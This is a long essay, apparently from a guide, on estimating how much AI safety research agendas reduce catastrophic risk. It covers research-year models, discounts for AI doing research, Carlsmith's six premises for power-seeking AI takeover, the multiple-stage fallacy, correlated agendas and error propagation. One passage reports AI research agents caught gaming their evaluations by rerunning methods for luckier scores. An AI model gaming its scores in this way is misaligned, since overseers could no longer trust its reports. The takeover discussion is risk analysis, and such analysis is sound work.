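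All these formulas require a figure for total research effort, which should usually be the total when the outcome is decided, not today's. Suppose 600 people work on technical safety and their number has long grown by 21% a year, the rate in the 2025 analysis. The field has then done about 3,500 researcher-years of work. If each doubling of that total reduces risk by one percentage point, an extra researcher-year is worth 4.2 microdooms based on today's total. But if the outcome is decided in five years and growth continues, the total by then will be about 9,000 and the extra year will be worth only 1.6 microdooms, because later recruits would have made most of its contribution anyway. The model counts only total effort, so the extra year is worth the same whether someone works it now or four years from now.

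### Counting research years instead of risk

Early work is worth more if it also affects what later researchers do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accounted for this in models it commissioned in 2023 to choose between programmes that bring people into the field. The models estimate quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), not risk. One QARY is roughly a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs).

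The models give other work a weight relative to that. A professor's hour counts as ten scientist's hours, and an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, counts ten times as much as robustness. For each participant, the model multiplies together

- hours of research
- type of researcher
- ability
- relevance of the research topic
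- productivity at that age
- a discount for later years
- the chance of still working in AI

and adds up the results over a career. It then subtracts the same sum for a world without the programme.

Subtracting the research that would have happened anyway can greatly reduce a programme's estimated effect. For a prize competition on detecting trojans, the modellers assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already 50% likely to be working on relevant trojan research. This gave their work an average relevance of 5.05 before the competition, compared with 5.15 afterwards. Crediting the competition with all of the entrants' later research would overstate its effect about fiftyfold.

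| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social comes out 170 times as cost-effective as hiring the scientist, mainly because it costs about $15 per participant. The modellers thought socials would be much harder to scale up than workshops or prizes, so they didn't conclude that everyone should fund socials.

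If a model stops at research years, people who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 50% can still use it. An organiser can also check some of the inputs within a year or two, such as how many people came and what they worked on afterwards, but nobody can check an estimate in microdooms.

But the weights include much of what the models seem to leave out. Saying that an hour on one topic is worth ten hours on another requires a view about how much risk each topic addresses, whether the research will succeed and whether developers will use it. Those are s, p, a and e, combined in one number that doesn't show how much each contributed. The weights also dominate the results. A hypothetical prize that costs $15,000 less, on a topic with a weight of 100 instead of 10, produces 490 QARYs instead of 26. Policy work has no value in this framework because it produces no research. QARYs can rank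 one workshop against another, but judging whether either is a better use of money than malaria nets requires an estimate of how much risk a QARY removes.

The estimate also depends heavily on a judgement about how to discount research in later years. The modellers value research a year from now 20% less than research today, because early researchers help a new topic grow. They suggest that interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. Others think later research is more valuable because it can use more advanced models. With a 20% discount, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time. If research is instead assumed to gain 20% in value each year, one research year today is worth only 0.23 in eight years' time. This 26-fold difference can determine whether a programme for students looks better than one for professionals.

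### When AI systems can do the research

AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research that people do now. If so, they would have produced some of today's results anyway, so c is lower than it looks.

People sometimes apply this discount to one kind of research and forget it for another. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* gives the example of research on preventing astronomical-scale suffering. Critics say this work can wait because, if alignment goes well, aligned AI systems can do it. But the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team, and part of Anthropic's, is to hand alignment research to AI systems too, so the critics should discount alignment research for the same reason. One reader replied that they already discount it.

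To be consistent, we should apply the same test to every agenda, but the discount can differ. Suppose people will do 3,000 researcher-years of work on a problem before the deciding moment, and AI systems will add the equivalent of 10,000. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra human year is inversely proportional to the total, so it falls to 3,000/13,000, or 23% of what it would have been. If AI systems are bad at that kind of research and add only 1,000, the value falls to 75%. Research that can wait until after people have trustworthy AI gets the largest discount, but less alignment research can wait because it is partly about how to get trustworthy AI.

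That calculation assumes that AI work adds to human work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people direct and judge a large number of AI researchers. The better people understand the problem, the more they get out of every AI system, so understanding gained today could be worth ten times as much later. Diminishing returns weaken that conclusion. If total output is H × A, where H is human understanding and A is AI labour, then under logarithmic returns its value is ln(H) + ln(A). A 1% improvement in H then adds the same amount however large A becomes, so more AI labour neither raises nor lowers the value of improving human understanding.

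Unfinished research might help people direct AI systems that do research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could ask these systems to continue even a hopelessly incomplete agenda, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The argument applies best to theory such as MIRI's, which might take people decades to finish.

One commenter thought short timelines still cut the value of such research by about a factor of ten, because the research takes time away from urgent work and might pass on bad ideas. Another pointed out that AI systems will pursue an agenda only if whoever controls them chooses it, so researchers should try harder to convince the leaders of AI companies. A third replied that outsiders can buy access to models nearly as good as the best. That reply holds only while companies keep selling such access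 and outsiders can afford enough of it.

A practical suggestion from the same discussion is to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. An agenda can therefore have a high c for its ideas and a low c for its software. ARC seems to be planning on something like this, since Christiano advertises in his post for an "automation lead" to help ARC automate its own work as fast as possible.

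Christiano still thinks AI will help, but "not enough to make our preparation irrelevant". If existing methods break down, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones. He expects that time to be chaotic, with AI systems speeding up everything else and immediate threats taking up much of people's attention. The AI systems' conceptual work might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. Even if their research were good, it would be hard to divide among many systems over a few months, and people might not understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it.

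This is a good argument against setting c to zero, but it doesn't establish a value for c. It is strongest for work like ARC's, which develops a new approach before anyone needs it. Christiano's 10% for ARC already covers only success before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' labour obsolete, so the discount in c should cover what AI systems would do before the deciding moment if ARC did nothing, without lowering p again for the same deadline.

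### How much research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on the share of its research and development that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of that work. We can't infer from that share how much faster the work gets done, because the slowest steps may still need people. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

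AI is also getting better at judging what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The most direct evidence on alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). They assigned teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known failures in small language models, such as flattery, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures.

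The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure and the humans couldn't revise theirs, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

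Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For this kind of work, that counts against the multiplicative picture, at least for research ideas. But people had chosen and checked the tests that the agents were trying to improve on, and when the agents worked towards only one test, their results didn't carry over to new situations. Human work on measuring a failure may therefore stay valuable after human work on fixing it has lost most of its value.

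All ten failures had existing tests, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Rohin Shah, who disputes the claim that Google DeepMind simply plans to leave alignment to AI, compares using AI to do research to hiring people. An employer who is bad at judging work may mistake bad work for good, and Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI.

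The discount should now be large for an agenda that trains models to stop flattering users. The discount for ARC's work is harder to estimate. Computers can check a proof, so AI systems may soon take over much of ARC's mathematics. But nobody has a test that shows whether an explanation of a trained network would reveal a hidden plan to deceive, and until somebody builds one, AI researchers have no score to improve.

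## Combining the factors: dependence and multiple routes

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer if each number is conditional on everything before it and the chain covers every way the outcome can happen. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a commuter carries an umbrella on 30% of days. If the two are independent, there is a 9% chance that it rains and she has the umbrella. If she reads a good weather forecast, the chance is close to 30%, because she mostly takes the umbrella on days when it rains. Even that figure would understate how often she stays dry in the rain if a friend sometimes gives her a lift when she has no umbrella.

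Most of the argument about these two conditions has been over estimates of the baseline risk, R, and one estimate in particular.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with more power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

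| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
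| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith described the result of about 5% as "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he did not give a new figure for each premise.

Carlsmith also listed three ways a chain like this can mislead. First, people have trouble imagining that the earlier premises are true and properly updating on them. Second, people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the answer. Third, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for cases like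 that.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

These worries come from an older argument, Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's estimates gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

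Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate a probability by listing stages make three mistakes. They don't update enough when they suppose that the earlier stages went well. If Trump won primary after primary, Silver's view of him was probably wrong, and the same error would affect Silver's numbers for the later stages. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Finally, they prefer probabilities near the middle, so they can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. To match the markets, Silver would have needed about 90% for one of the last two stages and about 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance.

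Yudkowsky's most extreme example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that somebody frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. But a commenter pointed out that the conditioning is hard to do. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one likely reason is that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to adjust most of his roughly 30 probabilities for explanations like this.

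MIRI's Nate Soares criticized Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the combined probability will be around 1 in 2ⁿ, or about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

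Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version, which gave 77% overall. When he tried all six premises, he got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake himself.

Soares also thought Carlsmith had made the wrong outcome depend on several conditions. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares offered a chain in which survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

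In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related objection, that Carlsmith asks whether people avoid a catastrophe rather than whether they reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that this framing leads people to underestimate the risk.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to be true. The chance that you get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be tiny, and listing the stages is the right way to show this. An argument with too few stages can hide necessary conditions, while too many stages can add unnecessary ones. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. Anything that would make several stages more likely at once should be its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might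 have been "Trump is a really effective campaigner".

In replies that Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarised, Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way but maintained that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith objects that people might survive even if not all three conditions in the survival chain hold. If humanity had even a 20% chance of surviving in futures where at least one condition fails, total survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%.

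Missing routes can't explain most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they did make up half, his 5% would become 10%, still far below Soares's 77%. The larger difference is in the probabilities they assign. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gives 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and 20% to the result being an existential catastrophe. Soares gives 95% to each of the last two. He expects few AI systems to be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, and he expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith thinks a vivid enough disaster could lead to research bans and international agreements,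 and this disagreement doesn't depend on how the probabilities are combined.

A long chain doesn't have to give a low answer. Soares got 69% from six stages. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes a calculation that gave 37.5% from eleven claims, which must average about 91% each if they simply multiply. The writer found 37.5% too high to believe and cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases, then raised the estimate a year later.

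Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5%, although by Soares's rule of thumb, halving the number of stages should make the answer eight times as large. But Carlsmith tried to make the two versions consistent rather than estimating them separately, so their agreement isn't good evidence against the charge.

The company Good Judgment provided a better test by asking superforecasters about the same six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that in May 2023 their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for all six premises being true was 1%, about five times as high.

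The gap is in the direction the charge predicts, but some of it could come from multiplying medians taken across different people. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But two of the three forecasters put the combined chance at 9%, so the median of all three answers is 9%. To get a group's view of a whole chain, it is therefore better to multiply each person's numbers first and then take the median.

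This criticism is a good reason to check a chain, but not to discard it. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly still has to make the same judgements about incentives, alignment and government responses, but other people can't tell which of those judgements they disagree with.

### The same mistake in estimates of an agenda

The six-factor formula for a research agenda also multiplies a chain of factors. An evaluator unsure about s, p, a, e and c might enter 0.5 for each, which gives a relative reduction of 3% for any agenda. If the evaluator then splits p into three steps and enters 0.5 for each, the result drops to 0.8%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the research.

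This mistake makes the future look too safe when people estimate risk, and too hard to change when they evaluate an agenda. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% because he multiplied six premises should be equally suspicious of a long list of reasons why alignment research will fail. Soares can reply that success does need many things to go right, and he may be correct. But he would have to show this for each agenda, since the number of conditions depends on what the agenda is trying to do.

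The evaluator can check the factors by estimating p as a whole before splitting it into steps. Suppose the first guess is 10% and the evaluator then lists five steps. Their probabilities have to average 63% to multiply to 10%. If the evaluator's estimates average only 50%, they multiply to 3%. Either the evaluator overlooked a difficulty when making the first guess, or estimated the later steps without accounting for what success at the earlier ones would show. The evaluator has to work out which happened, and shouldn't assume that the longer calculation is more careful.

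A chain also misses benefits that arrive by another route. The invented agenda from the first worked example has a 10% chance of reaching its goal and lowers a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that in 60% of the cases where it fails, its researchers still produce a modest monitoring tool. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the tool has an adoption of 0.8 and removes 5% of the risk it addresses, and the other factors stay the same, this route is worth

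20 × 0.5 × 0.54 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.108 percentage points

The by-product is worth slightly more than the goal, and an evaluator who considered only the goal would miss half the value.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes can also lead to an overestimate. Someone who lists ten minor ways for an agenda to help, each with a 5% chance, will calculate a 40% chance that at least one works if they assume the ten are independent. But if all ten depend on the same discovery, and that discovery has a 10% chance, the true figure can't be above 10%.

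Forgetting a condition also makes an estimate too high. For example, an evaluator of ARC's agenda might forget that developers have to run its tools throughout training. If half the developers who would accept an inspection of a finished model would refuse to change how they train, the correct value of a is half the estimate. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. By the same reasoning, a motivated proponent will be tempted to list fewer.

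### When success and adoption depend on the same thing

Suppose success and adoption each have a 30% chance, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Multiplying the two chances gives 9%. But success and adoption may both be more likely if alignment is easy, because researchers will find a method sooner and it will probably be cheaper to use.

| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
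| Chance that the research succeeds | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that developers adopt a successful method | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of both | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| Baseline risk | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Reduction, if the method removes all the risk where developers use it | 1.25 points | 0.35 points | 0.8 points |

The chance of success followed by adoption is 13%, nearly one and a half times the 9% from multiplying the averages. Five-sixths of successes happen in the easy world, so the chance of adoption given success is 43%, higher than the 30% average. An evaluator who used 30% would make the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

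But people also need the method least in the easy world. Suppose the agenda addresses all of the risk and nobody else would do the work, so that s, e and c are all 1. Multiplying the average risk by 9% gives a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. Correcting only for the link between success and adoption raises this to 2.6 points, which is further from the true answer of 0.8.

The formula gives the right answer if the evaluator starts from R and makes everything else conditional on it. Without the agenda, seven in eight catastrophes happen in the hard world. In futures that are heading for catastrophe, the research therefore has a 15% chance of success, and developers have a 26.7% chance of adopting the result if it succeeds:

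20 × 0.15 × 0.267 = 0.8 percentage points

Dependence can raise or lower the total reduction, depending on how much more dangerous the hard world is. If the baseline risks were 15% and 25%, the average would still be 20%, but the reduction would be 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.8 from multiplying averages.

Few people can estimate 26.7% directly, because they have to keep in mind both that a catastrophe was coming and that the research succeeded anyway. It is easier to do the calculation once for each kind of world, weight each answer by the probability of that world, and add the results. This applies Carlsmith's advice about shared causes to a research agenda by making the difficulty of alignment a premise instead of a hidden influence on several other premises.

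### Two agendas that address the same risk

Dependence also matters between agendas. If two agendas each have a 40% chance of completely removing the same risk, each removes 40% of it in expectation. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so together they remove 64% of the risk in expectation. If they always succeed or fail together, they remove 40%, and the second agenda adds nothing. With a baseline risk of 20%, the pair reduces the risk by 12.8 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second. Adding their separate reductions would give 16, which is too high in both cases.

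The same arithmetic applies to two methods that are certain to work but each catch only 40% of dangerous models. The share they catch together depends on how much the two sets of caught models overlap.

Christiano's case for ARC depends partly on how correlated other approaches are. Much current alignment research tries to understand and shape how models generalise, meaning how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. He calls this a promising set of bets but thinks they are highly correlated. Very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details, in which case none of these approaches will work. He also expects methods of monitoring and controlling AI systems to fail together, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody shows it to them.

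Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers can shape generalisation. If they can, each agenda that relies on this has an independent 60% chance of solving the problem. If they can't, all of these agendas fail. Each agenda's overall p is therefore 30%. The table compares how much a funder would raise the chance that at least one agenda succeeds by backing another such agenda or an unrelated one with a lower p.

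| Generalisation agendas already funded | Another generalisation agenda, p = 30% | Unrelated agenda, p = 20% | Unrelated agenda, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| One | 12 points | 14 points | 7 points |
| Two | 4.8 points | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Three | 1.9 points | 10.6 points | 5.3 points |

A funder who can pay for only one agenda should choose the one with the highest chance of success (p). Once two generalisation agendas have funding, an unrelated agenda with a 10% chance of success adds more to the chance that at least one succeeds than a third generalisation agenda with a 30% chance. Generalisation agendas alone can't raise that chance above 50%, however many are funded, because they all fail in the same half of cases.

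The same numbers apply to a funder who waits for results. If the first generalisation agenda fails, the chance that generalisation can be shaped at all falls from 50% to 29%. The next generalisation agenda's chance of success then falls from 30% to 17%, while an unrelated agenda's chance stays the same.

ARC's work could fail for some of the same reasons as other agendas. If superhuman AI arrives next year, nearly every agenda will run out of time, including ARC's. Developers who ignore one safety method may well ignore them all. But ARC's two bets about explaining neural networks could be right even if no training method produces a trustworthy model. Because most of the field's money goes to approaches that would fail together, ARC is more valuable than its 10% suggests.

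The extra value of an unrelated agenda depends on how likely the other approaches are to succeed when conditions favour them. Suppose each generalisation agenda has a 10% chance of working if generalisation can be shaped, so its p is 5%. A second one would add 4.5 percentage points, almost as much as the first, because the first would probably fail even if generalisation can be shaped. An unrelated agenda with a p of 4% would add only 3.8 points. A funder who thinks every agenda is unlikely to succeed therefore has much less reason to choose an unrelated agenda with a lower p.

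## How far the answer moves with the inputs

An evaluator may combine the factors correctly but enter the wrong numbers. Suppose the evaluator can only narrow each of s, p, a, e and c to a tenfold range, such as 3% to 30% for p, with a 90% chance that the right value is inside it. If all five values were at the top of their ranges, the answer would be 100,000 times as large as if all five were at the bottom. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some factors will be too high and others too low.

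### How errors grow in a product

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so a log scale makes it easiest to calculate how much the errors cancel. If each error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a normal distribution, the factor is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it.

- A tenfold range is 1 unit wide in base-10 logarithms. A normal curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each factor's standard deviation is 1 / (2 × 1.645) = 0.304.
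- Independent errors add by their squares. Five equal ones have a combined standard deviation of √5 × 0.304 = 0.68.
- The product's 90% range is therefore 2 × 1.645 × 0.68 = 2.236 units wide, and 10^2.236 is about 172.

The product ranges from a thirteenth of the median to 13 times the median. The mean is higher than the median because the top of the range is above the median by 12 times the median's value, while the bottom is below it by less than that value. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Each of the five factors has σ = 0.70, so σ² for the product is 5 × 0.49 = 2.45, and the mean is exp(1.225), or 3.4 times the median.

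The invented agenda from the first worked example lowers risk by 0.5% in relative terms. If that is the median, the 90% range runs from 0.04% to 6.6% and the mean is 1.7%. With the baseline fixed at 20%, the median is 1,000 microdooms and the mean is 3,400. Multiplying the five medians therefore understates the expected benefit, while multiplying the five means gives the right figure if the errors are independent.

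These numbers are only approximate because the lognormal curve extends above one, and no probability or fraction can. The invented agenda has s = 0.5. A tenfold range around that runs from 0.16 to 1.6, and the lognormal curve gives s a 16% chance of being above 1. When a factor is near 50%, it is better to apply the error to the odds. A tenfold range in the odds around 50% runs only from 24% to 76%, and the mean stays at 50%. At p = 10%, the two methods give similar answers. The 6.6% and the 1.7% are therefore too high for this agenda, and the lognormal rule works best for agendas whose factors are mostly small.

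Errors may also be correlated, because an evaluator who likes an agenda will tend to be generous about every factor. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the product's 90% range spans a factor of about 2,100 instead of 172.

Independent errors add by their squares, so the factor with the widest range on a log scale contributes the most uncertainty to the product. Suppose the high end of the range is 3 times the low end for each of four factors, and 100 times for a fifth. The high end of the product's range is then about 164 times the low end. Learning the four narrow factors exactly would reduce that ratio only to 100, while narrowing the fifth factor's ratio to 10 would reduce it to about 24. People can easily misjudge which factor matters most, because a range of 0.1% to 2% has a ratio of 20 but looks narrower than a range of 40% to 90%, which has a ratio of 2.25.

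### What this does to a ranking

Suppose an evaluator estimates that agenda A removes three times as much risk as agenda B, and both estimates have five errors of the size above. In natural logarithms, A's lead is ln 3, or 1.10. The error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.57, so the error in their ratio has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.57 = 2.21. A's lead is half a standard deviation, which makes it 69% likely that A removes more risk than B.

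The comparison improves if some errors affect both agendas equally. Two agendas might have the same s and a because they address the same threat model and need the same developers to adopt their methods. If the evaluator overestimates either factor, both estimates rise by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. With only three separate errors for each agenda, the standard deviation of the ratio falls to 1.71 and A's chance of being better rises to 74%.

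| Estimated ratio of A to B | Chance that A is better, no factors in common | Two of five factors in common |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 83% |
| 10 | 85% | 91% |
| 17 | 90% | 95% |

All of these figures assume that, before making the estimates, the evaluator had no reason to favour either agenda and considered a tenfold difference between them as plausible as a twofold one. Someone who expected most agendas to be about equally good should end up closer to 50%.

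A funder who has to choose today should still choose A, because its expected benefit is three times as large. But there is a 31% chance that this order is wrong, which is a good reason to keep evaluating both. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, Hazem Hassan suggested, as a hunch, acting on this kind of comparison only if one option looks at least five times as good as the other. On the assumptions here, a fivefold difference gives the right order about four times in five.

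### A 33-fold error in a career calculator

Hassan, then a first-year university student, published his career calculator in April 2026. He estimated that one early-career safety researcher did as much good as someone who donated $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's top charities. The calculator's default chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.75%, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety.

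A member of Samotsvety wrote to say that the group's figure was 25%, which is 33 times the 0.75% Hassan had cited. In Samotsvety (2022), eleven forecasters estimated the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest was four times Hassan's figure. Hassan had also attributed to the group a January 2026 forecast that didn't exist. He had used an AI model to find sources, and said he probably hadn't checked the number.

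In the calculator, the benefit is proportional to the chance of catastrophe. Entering 25% and leaving the other inputs unchanged would raise the $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. Hassan added a correction in May but left the article as it was. He warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too and advised people to enter their own. He still endorsed the article as a demonstration that, under assumptions sceptical about AI, even the lowest reasonable estimate of a safety career's impact is very high.

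The error didn't affect his own career choice, because he probably couldn't donate $5 million a year, let alone $170 million. But if he had used the same default to compare AI safety with preventing pandemics, a 33-fold error would have been more than enough to reverse a fivefold lead.

Correcting the source still leaves the answer uncertain. The highest estimate from a Samotsvety member was 30 times the lowest, so relying on one instead of the other could change the answer almost as much as the mistake did.

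Hassan thought two other inputs strongly affected the result, and he could find no empirical basis for either. One was the fraction of risk that each doubling of research removes, which he set at 5%. He reported that a value of 3% would lower the result to $1 million a year, but this figure is hard to reproduce. If the benefit is proportional to this fraction, the result should be about $3 million, or $1.5 million if the chance of catastrophe is also halved.

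The other input was the chance that something besides AI wipes out humanity in any given generation. The calculator divides 3.3 billion births per generation by a 2% chance of extinction per generation to get 165 billion future people. Hassan halves this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and adding the people alive now brings the total to about 90 billion. If the chance of extinction were 0.2% per generation, the total would be over 800 billion and the career would look nine times as valuable. This tenfold change in an input unrelated to AI or research moves the answer almost as much as a tenfold change in the baseline risk.

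### From 830 life-years to 5 million

Another estimate, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, put the benefit of one safety researcher at 830 years of human life with low inputs and 5 million years with middle ones. The writer spent only a couple of hours on it and meant it as a rough sketch. The writer also planned an upper estimate, in which people live until the end of the universe, but the numbers were too large to calculate with.

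The two answers differ by a factor of about 6,000, which comes from four inputs:

| Input | Low version | Middle version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field's research succeeds | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Reduction in risk if it succeeds | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
| Researchers who share the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |

The chance of success accounts for almost half the gap on a log scale. The difference in life-years comes mostly from timing. In the low version, extinction happens in 30 years, when the average person would have had 10 years left to live, and in the middle version it happens in 10 years, when they would have had 50. An earlier catastrophe makes the research more valuable in this model because the low version counts only people alive today, who lose more years by dying sooner.

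The wording doesn't make clear whether the reductions are absolute or relative. The low version's "a 1% decrease in the final risk" sounds relative, but the calculation multiplies the reduction directly by the life-years at stake without using a baseline risk. That is right only if the reduction is absolute or if extinction is otherwise certain. If the writer meant 5% of a 20% risk, the middle answer should be 1 million life-years instead of 5 million, and the low one 166 instead of 830. Both answers are also averages for the whole field, not marginal values.

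The low answer is more extreme than any of the inputs behind it. Suppose the middle inputs are medians, and each input has only a 5% chance of being as unfavourable as its low version. If the errors are independent, the chance that the final answer is as low as 830 life-years is much smaller than 5%. To find the answer that does have a 5% chance, we square the logarithms of the four ratios, add them and take the square root. The result is the logarithm of about 120, so the answer is the median divided by 120, or roughly 41,000 life-years. A lower bound calculated by setting every input to a pessimistic value assumes that all the inputs turn out badly together.

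### Bates's 5,000 simulated forecasts

An evaluator can give every input a distribution, instead of using one low and one middle case, and calculate the answer thousands of times. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, did this for the baseline risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

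Bates borrowed the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. Scientists estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as how often life arises. Sandberg and his colleagues collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly picked one at random for each and multiplied them. The mean was 53 million civilisations, but the median was 100 and 30% of the results were below one. The average can therefore be large even when there is a good chance that no such civilisations exist.

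For AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in existential risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed people build the AI and asked separately whether somebody would deliberately give it a catastrophic task. Each of 5,000 simulations took one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, then multiplied the six answers.

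| Method | Risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI |
|---|---|
| Average each question's answers, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Mean of the 5,000 simulations | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulations | 1.6% |

About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The results are lopsided because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the product small however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and used the 1.6% as a headline figure.

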